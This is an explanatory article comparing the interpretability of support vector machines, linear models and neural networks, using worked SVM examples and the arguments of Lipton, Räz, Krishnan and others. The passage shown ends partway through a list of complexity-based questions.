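# Are support vector machines and other simple models more interpretable than neural networks?

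## The claim and the two kinds of model it compares

In machine learning, a model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to examples. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam or not spam, or high or low risk of dying from pneumonia. Interpretability is, roughly, how well a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its answer. Many people in the field hold that simple models are interpretable and that neural networks, the large layered models behind image recognition and chatbots, are not. *Transparent AI* (2025) gives the usual version of this claim, which is that a person can interpret a linear model directly from its coefficients, whereas a neural network typically needs either a specialized design or an explanation method applied after training.

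People often count the support vector machine, or SVM, among the simple models. It is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. It dates from the 1990s, and researchers still use it. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) includes it among twelve standard methods for predicting which fragments of mutated tumour protein will provoke an immune response. Whether SVMs are simple is less clear than the usual version of the claim suggests.

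### Two surveys, opposite marks

Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, score twelve methods from 1 to 5 for how interpretable they are without outside help. Linear regression gets 5, the SVM gets 4 and the neural network gets 1. These scores are rough judgements, and the one for the autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, is 3 in the survey's chart but 2 in its text.

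Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, assess models on three kinds of transparency: whether a person can carry out the whole calculation, whether each part has a meaning, and whether mathematical analysis can show how the method works. SVMs and multilayer neural networks fail all three. They rate SVMs as more opaque even than ensembles of decision trees, which combine the votes of many separate models.

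Much of this disagreement arises because the two teams have different kinds of SVM in mind. A linear SVM separates the classes with a flat boundary, while a kernel SVM can use a curved one. Wetzel and colleagues call SVMs highly interpretable, "particularly in their linear form", and rate them only slightly lower when the kernel is complicated, because they say a person can still trace the influence of individual training examples. Their applications are mostly kernel SVMs from physics, where an expert chose the kernel to suit the problem. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a boundary "in a high or infinite-dimensional space", which fits a kernel SVM but not a linear one.

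The survey's table has a single row for both. This is a gap because the table treats logistic regression as transparent, and logistic regression decides between two classes with the same kind of formula as a linear SVM. The three crosses are also hard to reconcile with drug-discovery work the survey mentions, in which researchers coloured a molecule's atoms by the weights of a trained linear SVM to guide changes to the compound.

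Other rankings have the same problem. In the table of techniques in its *Annexe 2*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, rates linear regression high, SVMs low and neural networks very low, which puts its ranking between those of the surveys. The ICO adds that an SVM's rating depends on how many dimensions it works in. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) groups SVMs with multilayer networks as models that people typically don't consider interpretable, partly because of their complex decision boundaries, but a linear SVM's decision boundary isn't complex.

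Researchers also disagree about how to classify models other than the SVM. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) call deep learning "barely interpretable" and simpler machine learning "somewhat interpretable". Their examples of simpler machine learning include ensembles of decision trees, which meet none of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' criteria. Gambhir and colleagues also warn that any such ranking is subjective, since the user decides what counts as understood. A comparison that goes beyond these labels has to examine the models' formulas.

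### A linear classifier and its margin

A feature is one measured input to a model, such as a patient's age or the count of a word in an email. Write x for the list of an example's features. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and decides by the sign of the sum:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and w·x is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching entry of x. The model assigns an example to the positive class if f(x) is positive and to the negative class if f(x) is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. It is a straight line with two features, a plane with three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent, with more than three.

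Many lines can usually separate the same two groups of points, and the linear SVM picks the one with the widest empty band around it. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) gives each training example xᵢ a label yᵢ of +1 or −1 and requires yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for all of them. The score w·xᵢ + b must therefore be at least 1 for every positive example and at most −1 for every negative one, which keeps the band between them empty.

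The margin is the width of the empty band. It equals 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), because f changes by ‖w‖ for each unit of distance straight across the boundary and rises by 2 across the band, from −1 to +1. So the widest band comes from the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints. Carmichael and Marron measure from the boundary to one edge, so their margin is half of this.

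Real classes overlap, and then no line satisfies every constraint. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, dealt with this by letting examples break the rule at a price. The now standard form of their "soft margin" is:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Each ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of its edge of the band. The analyst chooses C, which sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized. A higher C gives a narrower band with fewer examples inside it.

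The solution has a form that matters a good deal for interpretability:

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

The weights are a sum of training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a number αᵢ between 0 and C. This number is zero for every example outside the band on the correct side. The examples with αᵢ above zero are the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the band, inside it, or on the wrong side. Only they determine the boundary, so retraining without the other examples gives the same one. They can be a small minority of the training examples; Cortes and Vapnik give a ratio as low as 0.03 on a real problem.

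The smallest possible case fits on the back of an envelope. Take one positive example at (2, 2) and one negative example at (0, 0). Both have to be support vectors, since there is nothing else to hold the boundary in place. The widest band between two points runs at right angles to the line joining them, so w points along that line and its two entries are equal. Requiring f = −1 at (0, 0) gives b = −1. Requiring f = 1 at (2, 2) then means that twice the first weight plus twice the second must come to 2, so each weight is 0.5. Calling the two features p and q:

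f(x) = 0.5p + 0.5q − 1

The length of w is √(0.25 + 0.25), about 0.707, so the margin is 2/0.707 = 2.83, which is the distance between the two points. The alphas of the two classes must have equal sums, so both examples get the same α. Since α(2, 2) − α(0, 0) must equal (0.5, 0.5), α is 0.25. A new point at (1, 2) scores 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, so it is positive and lies halfway between the boundary and the edge of the band.

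This small model also shows that the weights of a linear SVM depend on the analyst's choice of C as well as on the data. Carmichael and Marron prove that on separable data the soft margin has no effect once C exceeds 2/G², where G is the gap between the classes. Here G² is 8, so the threshold is 0.25. When C is 0.1, the cap on the alphas takes effect, so the weights shrink to 0.2 each and the band widens to 7.07, with both points inside it. The direction of w stays the same in this example, but it can change on larger data sets. Carmichael and Marron show that when the classes are equal in size and C is small enough, w points from the average of one class to the average of the other.

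### How a kernel bends the boundary

Put the expression for w back into the classifier and the weights disappear from view:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) + b

For the point (1, 2) this gives 0.25 × (2 + 4) − 0.25 × 0 − 1 = 0.5, the same score as before. The new input now enters only through xᵢ·x, which acts as a crude measure of how similar it is to each support vector. A kernel SVM swaps in a different measure of similarity, the kernel k:

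f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

A kernel can give an SVM a curved boundary because the SVM finds a flat boundary in a different set of features. For inputs with two features, p and q, expanding the quadratic kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)² shows that it equals the ordinary dot product of two longer lists, one built from x and one from z, each of the form (p², √2·pq, q²). The SVM's boundary is flat in the space of these three new features but can be curved in the original two. For example, the equation p² + q² = 4 describes a plane in the new space and a circle of radius 2 in the original one.

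Train the same two points with the quadratic kernel and the alphas come out at 1/32 each, with b = −1 again:

f(x) = (p + q)²/8 − 1

The boundary has become two parallel lines, p + q = 2.83 and p + q = −2.83, with the negative class between them. The point (1, 2) is still positive, but barely, with a score of 0.125. The point (−2, −2) has changed from negative to positive, since the linear SVM scores it −3 and the kernel SVM scores it +1. The two training examples did not change and give no information about that corner of the plane, so the new classification comes from the kernel.

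This toy formula is close to the kind of result behind Wetzel and colleagues' high mark. In *Kernel methods for interpretable machine learning of order parameters*, Ponte and Melko (2017) trained SVMs with a quadratic kernel to distinguish ordered from disordered states in simulated magnets, where each of many small "spins" points up or down. After rescaling, the SVM's decision function agreed almost perfectly with the squared magnetization, which is the square of the average spin and has the same form as (p + q)². Physicists already use this quantity to describe this kind of order, so a kernel SVM can be readable, at least to them.

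Here too, the result depends on C. Ponte and Melko's SVM learned the squared magnetization when C was one millionth, but when C was one million, it squared the magnetization within a fixed distance of each spin and added up the results. The two versions classified about equally well. *Learning multiple order parameters with interpretable machines* (2018) calls the quadratic kernel "highly interpretable" but notes that it covers only simple kinds of order, like this magnetization. Physicists designed their own kernels for more complicated kinds.

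Outside cases like these, the list of new features becomes too long to read. Cortes and Vapnik point out that a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 on 200 features may require a billion of them. With some popular kernels, in which similarity falls off with distance, the list is infinite. The computer can still run the model because it only evaluates k. But a person can't read the weights, and is left with the support vectors, their alphas, and whatever explanation methods can make of them.

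### A neural network in the same notation

A neural network begins with the same w·x + b. One unit of the network computes such a sum and passes the result through a nonlinear step, for example "replace negative numbers with zero". A layer is a row of these units working side by side, and the next layer treats their outputs as its features. With one hidden layer:

h = σ(Wx + c)

f(x) = v·h + b

W holds one row of weights for each hidden unit, c holds their constants, σ is the nonlinear step, and v holds the weights of the final sum. Deeper networks can repeat the first line any number of times. Without the nonlinear step, the whole network would be a linear classifier, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

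A very small network can match the kernel SVM above. One hidden unit computes max(0, p + q), another computes max(0, −p − q), and the output is their sum minus √8, or about 2.83. The boundary is again the pair of lines p + q = ±2.83, so this network and the quadratic-kernel SVM agree on the class of every possible input. The network is also as easy to follow as the SVM. Physicists have interpreted similarly small networks on real problems. Wetzel and colleagues describe one with just two hidden units that learned to detect the transition between phases of a simulated magnet. The researchers inspected the network and confirmed that it had learned the magnetization.

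Support vector machines have resembled neural networks from the start. Cortes and Vapnik called their invention a support-vector *network*, and wrote that its decision function can "be described as a two layer network". Each hidden unit compares the input with one support vector, and the output unit adds up the comparisons. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons of 1962, the forerunners of today's neural networks, also had a fixed first stage and a trained linear last stage. In practice, neural networks moved away from this design in 1986 with back-propagation, a method for adjusting the weights of every layer together.

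A kernel SVM does differ from a network in where its hidden units come from. In the SVM they are training examples, which a person can look up. The analyst fixes the kernel before training, and training then leads to a single best decision function. In a network, the rows of W are whatever training arrives at. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that training a deep network relies on approximate search over a loss surface that nobody can fully observe. Linear and kernel SVMs both have a clear advantage here, so of the three crosses the paper gives SVMs, the one for algorithmic transparency is the hardest to defend.

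The models also differ in size. With 30 features, a linear SVM has 31 parameters, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 3,201. A kernel SVM with 1,000 support vectors stores all 1,000 examples with their alphas and labels, which is more than 31,000 numbers, about ten times as many as the network. Modern deep networks are far larger, with millions or billions of parameters. A user who has the code can inspect every one of these, as Gambhir and colleagues say, but only in the sense that one could work out the next output of a random number generator by hand.

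### The premises of the claim

"Simple models are more interpretable than neural networks" packs several statements together, and they need different kinds of evidence.

1. *The formula is short.* This is true of a linear SVM with a handful of features. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, build it into their measurements by counting a linear model's non-zero coefficients. They use such counts only to compare models within one family, because they see no way to compare interpretability directly across families, and a comparison across families is exactly what the claim makes. Length also depends on the data. The ICO notes that even linear regression becomes less interpretable as features pile up.

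2. *The parts of the formula have meanings.* A weight of 0.5 ought to tell a person something about the feature it multiplies. That requires a feature which itself means something, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that a linear model built on heavily engineered inputs loses this property. It also requires that the weight mean what it seems to mean.

3. *People understand simple models better and use them better.* No amount of algebra can establish this; someone has to run the experiment. Wetzel and colleagues observe that people find a model more interpretable when they feel they could code it by hand, and that feeling one understands is not the same as understanding.

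4. *Neural networks lack all of this.* For a large network the first premise plainly fails. Whether its parts have meanings that a person could find with enough work is an open empirical question, and the two-unit network above shows that nothing in the definition of a network rules it out.

5. *So people should prefer simple models where the stakes are high.* The standard story here is a study of pneumonia patients by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) retells. Of the models the researchers trained to predict who would die, a neural network was the most accurate, and they rejected it. The ICO likewise recommends linear models for credit scoring and for predicting disease risk, because they are easier to oversee. But this last statement is advice, and it does not follow from the other four alone. It also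 depends on how much accuracy the simple model gives up, and on whether a good enough explanation of the complex one would have served instead.

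## What "interpretable" can mean and how it is measured

People often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016) noticed this in papers and concluded, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that the word covers several distinct ideas. Three of them, simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, concern how a model works. The fourth, post-hoc explanation, concerns what someone can learn about a model's outputs without necessarily knowing how it works.

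### Lipton's four notions

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation that leads to the output. Suppose a linear SVM sorts pneumonia patients into high and low risk using four measurements, with these invented weights:

f = 0.03 × age + 0.1 × breaths per minute + 0.2 × blood urea − 0.02 × blood pressure − 3

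A 70-year-old who takes 24 breaths a minute, with a urea level of 8 and a blood pressure of 110, scores 2.1 + 2.4 + 1.6 − 2.2 − 3 = 0.9, so the model classifies the patient as high-risk. A nurse could work this out on paper in a minute or two. "Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton argues that its meaning can vary by only a few orders of magnitude, because people can only calculate so much.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. In the pneumonia model, the weight of 0.1 means that each extra breath per minute adds 0.1 to the risk score. A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, since a person can multiply numbers without knowing what they stand for.

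Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. They can't do this for modern deep learning, where the training methods work well for reasons that Lipton says nobody fully understands. A proof about training is of limited use to someone who wants to know what a particular model does. *Scope of Interpretability*, part of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, describes algorithm transparency as requiring knowledge only of the algorithm, not of the data or the learned model.

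A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. It can be a sentence, a picture, or a list of similar cases, such as earlier tumours that resemble one the model has called malignant. For image classifiers, researchers often compute a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that two images that differ by one pixel may have very different maps. He also thinks people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, since they can give reasons for a decision but nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

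Post-hoc explanation lets developers keep their most accurate model, but a plausible explanation can be false. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where talk of an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

### "Not strictly more interpretable"

Lipton used these distinctions to argue that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep neural networks. He had already raised this doubt about large-scale linear classifiers, the kind companies use, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015).

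He grants that linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency. But they lose simulatability when they have too many features, because a person can work through a compact neural network faster than a linear model with tens of thousands of weights. They also lose decomposability when the features are heavily engineered, because a weight has no clear meaning if the feature it multiplies doesn't have one.

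Lipton thinks this happens often in practice. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need hand-engineered features to reach similar accuracy. He cites his own work with David Kale and Randall Wetzel on medical records, in which linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one step at a time) only if they were no longer decomposable.

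The argument depends on whether the comparison holds the inputs or the accuracy fixed. Given the same inputs, the linear model has the shorter calculation in any realistic comparison. To reach the same accuracy, though, it may need so many features, or such strange ones, that it loses this advantage. Räz (2024) raises a similar objection in *ML interpretability*, arguing that adding inputs makes every kind of model harder to grasp, so this isn't a special weakness of linear models.

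Lipton's comparison also gives deep networks too much credit. Decomposability requires meaningful inputs, parameters and calculations, and using raw data makes only the inputs meaningful. The brightness of a pixel has a meaning, but nobody can read off the meaning of the millions of weights that a network applies. A linear model on engineered features lacks meaningful inputs, and the network lacks meaningful parameters and calculations, so neither is decomposable. This refutes the claim that linear models are always more interpretable, but it doesn't show that deep networks are ever more decomposable than linear ones.

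### Openness in principle and effective transparency

Anyone who has a neural network's files can print all its weights, so the network has the same openness in principle as a linear SVM. The two differ in effective transparency, which is what a person can work out from the printed weights.

A person who reads one weight per second needs about 14 hours to read through a linear SVM with 50,000 weights. A person who does one multiplication per second needs about 32 years to compute a single output of a network that uses each of its billion weights once, which is too long to count as a "reasonable time" under any definition.

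If the linear SVM with 50,000 weights uses word counts as features, a patient person could check its classification of one email in an hour or so without grasping the whole model. An email with 150 different words needs only 150 multiplications, because all the other counts are zero. Lipton sees the same split in decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The whole tree may be enormous even though the path to any one answer is short. He suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two types, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

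Other "transparent" systems also become harder to understand as they grow. *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a discussion of a 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that a program with 200 logical rules might be more transparent than a statistical network with 200 nodes, but raises the question of what happens when there are 100,000 of each.

Being able to inspect a model still matters. Gambhir and colleagues put proprietary models at the bottom of their ranking, below deep networks that anyone can inspect, and argue that nobody can interpret an inaccessible model, however simple its mechanism. By that standard, a four-weight linear SVM is opaque to everyone it affects if the company that owns it keeps it secret.

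Philosophers also distinguish explaining from understanding. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable. In one standard account, an explanation deduces an event from general laws and particular facts. Adding premises makes the deduction harder to follow, but it's still an explanation. On this view, interpreting a model means turning one explanation of it into another that is easier to understand. A complete list of a network's weights and operations would then explain its output correctly but be useless to almost everyone, because people who ask for explainable AI usually want an explanation they can understand.

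### Five cases

The table applies the three kinds of transparency to five models. It omits post-hoc explanation because one can attempt that with any of them.

| Model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM on four medical measurements | Yes: four multiplications and a sum | Yes: each measurement and weight has a meaning | Yes: training has one best solution |
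| Linear SVM on 50,000 word counts | Not as a whole, though a person can check one short text | Yes, word by word | Yes, for the same reason |
| Linear model on heavily engineered features | Yes, if the features are few and someone supplies their values | No: the weights multiply quantities that are hard to describe | Yes for the final fit, but not for the design of the features |
| Network of a few neurons | Yes: a handful of sums | Sometimes: it depends on what the hidden units compute | No: the result can depend on the starting weights |
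| Linear classifier on a large network's internal activations | No: the inputs require the large network's whole calculation | No, unless someone has found out what the activations mean | Yes for the classifier, no for the network that feeds it |

The models in the top and bottom rows can have exactly the same form. Activations are the numbers a network's units produce on the way to its answer, and a researcher can train a linear SVM on them just as on medical measurements. The same software and the same proof that training works apply to both. But the activations result from training the network, and nobody chose what any of them should stand for. Lipton's definition of decomposability excludes models with "anonymous features", and activations are a clear example of such features. So the label "linear SVM" doesn't settle whether a model is interpretable, even when everyone agrees on the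 definition.

The network of a few neurons is the opposite case, because a person can follow the finished model but can't count on the training. Consider a network with two hidden units that replace negative sums with zero, trained on the examples from the previous section, with one class at (2, 2) and the other at (0, 0). If both units start with weights of −1 on each feature and a constant of −1, their sums are −5 at the first point and −1 at the second, so both units output zero for both examples. Small changes to the weights leave these outputs at zero, so the usual training method can't determine which way to move them. Other starting weights can lead to a perfect classifier, but with these the network never learns to tell the points apart, whereas a linear SVM can't get stuck in this way.

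The "yes" for decomposability in the top two rows means only that a person can say what each weight does in the calculation, not that the weight describes the world correctly. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

### Why linear models and decision trees are easy to grasp

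Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world, and considers only the first. He asks what lets a person grasp the function that a trained model computes, for instance by anticipating how changing an input will affect the output.

For linear models, he gives four reasons. The function has a simple geometrical form, which a person can draw when there are one or two inputs. Each weight directly gives the strength of its feature. The features' contributions are added together, so a person can study them one at a time. A given change in an input always has the same effect on the output, which is true only of linear models. In the pneumonia example, ten more breaths per minute add 1 to every patient's score.

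A kernel SVM generally lacks this last property. The quadratic-kernel SVM from the previous section has the formula (p + q)²/8 − 1. Raising p by 1 increases the score by 0.875 at the point (1, 2) but lowers it by 0.625 at (−2, −1), so what a person learns about the effect of p at one point can be wrong at another.

Räz's analysis covers models that output a number, and it is harder to apply to classifiers. Ten more breaths per minute would move a patient with a score of −0.5 into the high-risk class, but wouldn't change the class of a patient who scores −3 or 3. Logistic regression, which outputs a probability, has a similar problem. *Are logistic models really interpretable* explains that the model adds up its weighted inputs in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), then converts the total to a probability with a nonlinear formula.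 Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%. So even for the standard example of an interpretable model, a person can't read an input's effect on the probability directly from its weight.

Decision trees are easy to grasp for different reasons than linear models. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one answer for each, and every region has a short description, such as "over 65 and more than 30 breaths a minute". A person can't infer how the tree behaves in one region from how it behaves in another, so they have to start from the whole layout and work down, whereas with a linear model they can start from any single point and work up. Räz finds that the functions small trees compute don't have to be linear, smooth, continuous or even consistently rising or falling. The only functions that both linear models and trees can compute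 are constants, which give the same answer for every input. He concludes that linear models and trees are two separate paradigms of interpretability.

Räz also names four things that make any model harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves in single features, and more complicated interactions between features. These trade off against each other. A generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, allows almost any curve but no interactions. A small tree can be easy to read even if it has a complicated interaction, such as a branch that combines several features. He thinks these trade-offs may make it impossible to give every model a single interpretability score, as the rankings in the previous section try to do.

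A small linear SVM is easier to grasp than a deep network, which usually does badly on all four counts. A kernel SVM on four features is harder to rank, because it has few inputs but can have complicated curves and interactions.

### Krishnan's case against the term

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) goes further and argues from this variety that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. If nobody has an adequate account of the concept, nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few weights, correctly defines it.

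Part of the trouble is that people may want to know either what caused an output or what justifies it, and for a neural network these are different. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who answers "why do you think that?" by describing how their neurons are firing.

Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to some other end, and that people should discuss that end directly. People worried about discrimination can examine the training data and test the model's decisions for bias without understanding its inner workings. For those unsure whether to believe the model, a record of reliability may be enough. Treating interpretability as the problem rules out such solutions in advance. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue similarly in *All you need is…. justification* that goals such as fairness and the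 ability to contest a decision are better served by algorithms that help people understand why a decision is correct than by openness about how the algorithm works.

Räz gives the best reply to the point about meaning. Mathematicians prove different theorems by very different methods, but nobody concludes that "proof" is meaningless, because it's fairly clear in each case what counts as a good one. Similarly, one can say exactly what a person grasps about a linear model and what they grasp about a tree. Krishnan's argument is a good objection to calling SVMs "interpretable" without saying in what sense. It is much weaker against "simulatable", which a researcher can test by timing how long people take to work out a model's output by hand.

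Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, accepts much of what Krishnan says about discrimination, but argues that a good overall record doesn't show whether to trust a particular output. Software can flag an unusual case without showing whether the model handled it sensibly. When a doctor and a model reach different conclusions from the same measurements, knowing which measurements the model used isn't enough either. With the linear SVM above, the doctor can see that 2.4 points of the patient's score came from fast breathing, and can object that the patient had just climbed the stairs. Buijsman suspects that whether people catch more mistakes when they know the reasons for a model's output is partly an empirical question. User studies have since tested this, with mixed results. Krishnan herself says she hasn't made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

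### Three levels of measurement

To compare models by a definition like simulatability, researchers need a way to measure it. *When do we need interpretability?* (Peng, 2017) quotes the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who complained that some researchers tested whether a system was useful in an application and took usefulness as evidence of interpretability. Others, they said, began by claiming that a class of models was interpretable, such as sparse linear models (which have few non-zero weights), and then used a number as a proxy for interpretability. This second approach is circular when the question is whether simple models are more interpretable, because it assumes the answer.

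*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of interpretability into three levels. The most demanding level uses real tasks and the people who normally do them. To compare a linear SVM with a neural network on pneumonia cases, researchers would give each model to doctors and measure how well the doctors treat patients or catch the model's errors. This is slow and expensive, but it measures what people care about.

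The middle level still tests people but gives them a simpler task, so researchers can use volunteers without medical training. They might show volunteers an input and an explanation, ask them to predict the model's output, and score their answers to measure simulatability. They might also ask which change to the input would alter the output, or which of two explanations is better. Asking which explanation is better gives the weakest evidence, since people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them.

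At the cheapest level, researchers involve no people and compute a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the depth of a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the class of models is interpretable. Without such experiments, a low value shows only that the model is small.

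Researchers can assess some of the properties on Lipton's list without recruiting volunteers. They establish algorithmic transparency by proof, and Lipton says they can show directly whether a model has a given form of transparency. For post-hoc explanations, he asks them to state an objective and provide evidence that the explanations meet it.

### Why proxies cannot rank different kinds of model

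Proxies work fairly well within one model family. If two linear SVMs use features from the same list and one has 5 non-zero weights while the other has 500, the smaller one is easier to simulate. Proxies are less reliable when they count different things. A non-zero weight is one number. A support vector is a training example, so with 30 features it is a list of 30 numbers. A split in a decision tree is a question, and most predictions use only some of the tree's questions. There is no mathematical rule for how many splits are as hard to understand as one support vector.

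The number of support vectors can't be used to rank different kinds of SVM by interpretability. A linear SVM with four features and 1,000 support vectors reduces to four weights and a constant, because the support vectors combine into a single list of weights and are then no longer needed. A kernel SVM with 20 support vectors usually can't be reduced this way, so each prediction requires comparing the input with all 20. The linear SVM is far easier to use by hand, even though it has fifty times as many support vectors. Analysts can also raise a linear SVM's count by choosing a smaller C, which widens the margin, without making the formula longer.

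A worse problem with counting non-zero weights is that it ignores the complexity of the features. Suppose z is the probability of death that a large neural network predicts for a patient. The classifier f = z − 0.5 is linear and has one non-zero weight. By this proxy it's simpler than the pneumonia model with four measurements, but a person would have to work through the entire network to compute z. Real feature engineering is rarely this extreme, but replacing many plain measurements with a few complicated ones also reduces the number of weights by making the features more complex.

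Most of these counts also capture only the model's size, one of the four things on Räz's list. They leave out how sharply the function curves and how the features interact, which are the main differences between a linear SVM and a kernel SVM trained on the same data. Billa and colleagues were right to compare counts only within model families. Complexity theory offers a way to compare models across families by measuring how much computation it takes to answer a particular question about a model, such as which features were enough to determine its decision.

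## What a linear boundary lets a person work out

The claim that simple models are more interpretable is strongest for linear classifiers, which include linear SVMs. Anyone who has the weights can work out how each feature affects the score, how far an input lies from the decision boundary, and what change would flip the decision. Theorists have also proved that computers can answer some questions quickly for linear classifiers but probably not for neural networks. These results don't extend to kernel SVMs in general, because their boundaries can curve.

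### One weight, one effect

The formula for a linear classifier shows why a given change has the same effect on every input, as Räz observed. If an input changes from x to x + d, the score changes by w·d, which doesn't depend on x.

A person can therefore learn facts about the whole model without running it. The invented pneumonia model has weights of 0.1 for breaths per minute and 0.2 for blood urea, so for every patient, two extra breaths per minute raise the risk score as much as one extra unit of urea. Since the weight on urea is positive, a higher urea level can never move a patient from high risk to low risk if the other measurements stay the same. For a neural network, someone would usually have to prove this for all possible inputs, because testing a sample of patients could miss an exception.

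This guarantee covers changes to one feature while the others stay fixed, which is rare when features are correlated.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary and the nearest point on the boundary both have short formulas:

distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

nearest point = x − f(x) w / ‖w‖²

As with the margin, this works because the score changes by ‖w‖ for each unit of distance moved perpendicular to the boundary. Reaching a score of zero in any other direction takes a longer move.

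The two-point SVM has the formula f(x) = 0.5p + 0.5q − 1. The point (1, 2) scores 0.5 and ‖w‖ is 0.707, so the point lies 0.5/0.707 ≈ 0.71 from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (1, 2) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0.5)/0.5 = (0.5, 1.5), where the score is 0.25 + 0.75 − 1 = 0. Someone who could change only p would have to move the point farther, by a distance of 1, to reach the boundary at (0, 2). In either case, the decision flips just past the boundary.

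The same arithmetic works for the pneumonia patient, whose score of 0.9 counted as high-risk. The model would call the patient low-risk if they took just over 9 fewer breaths a minute, if their urea were just over 4.5 units lower, or if they were just over 30 years younger. The nearest point on the boundary differs from the patient in all four features, mostly in urea (3.5 units lower) and breathing rate (1.8 breaths a minute lower).

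Age can't be changed, but a person can leave it out and apply the formula to breathing and urea alone. The answer is then 1.8 fewer breaths and 3.6 units less urea. These changes would alter the model's output but may not improve the patient's health. The formula also treats one year, one breath and one unit of urea as equal distances, which is an arbitrary choice.

### Training has one best set of weights

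Training a linear SVM is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. *Lagrange Multipliers and Duality with Applications to Constrained Support Vector Machine* (2025) proves that there is exactly one optimal solution when a boundary can separate the classes without error.

For overlapping classes, *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) gives a short argument that the best weights are still unique. If two different lists of weights tied for the lowest objective value, the list halfway between them, with the constants and shortfalls also averaged, would satisfy all the constraints and have an even lower value, so the two lists can't both have been the best. The value would be lower because the objective includes the squares of the weights, and the square of the average of two different numbers is always less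 than the average of their squares. For example, weights of 1 and 3 have an average square of 5, while the weight halfway between them has a square of 4.

The argument doesn't cover the constant b, which isn't part of the squared length. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) gives the exact condition under which the weights and the constant are both unique.

The two-point SVM can violate this condition. When C is 0.1, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.2, but every b from −1 to 0.2 gives the same value of the training objective, because moving the boundary towards one point adds as much to that point's shortfall as it takes off the other's. The SVM classifies both points correctly with b = −0.4 but puts (0, 0) in the wrong class with b = 0.1. *A Theory of the Risk* breaks ties by taking the b closest to zero, which here would put (0, 0) exactly on the boundary.

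The constant can also be a problem on larger data sets. Carmichael and Marron trained linear SVMs on 21 points from one class and 20 from the other. When C was small enough, the SVM assigned every point to the larger class, even though its weights pointed in a good direction. Two people who train a linear SVM on the same data with the same C should get the same weights, but they may need to check the constant.

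### Three questions for any classifier

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues tested the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks by measuring how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions. The models they studied take yes/no features, written as 1 and 0, and either accept or reject each input.

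They illustrate their questions with a journal that uses a model to reject papers:

- *Fewest changes.* How few features would have to change to flip the decision? The editor might tell an author to improve the motivation and delete two formulas.
- *Smallest sufficient reason.* What is the smallest set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are? A paper might be certain of rejection because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
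- *Counting completions.* If some features are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? The journal might accept only one in 20 papers that don't cite it.

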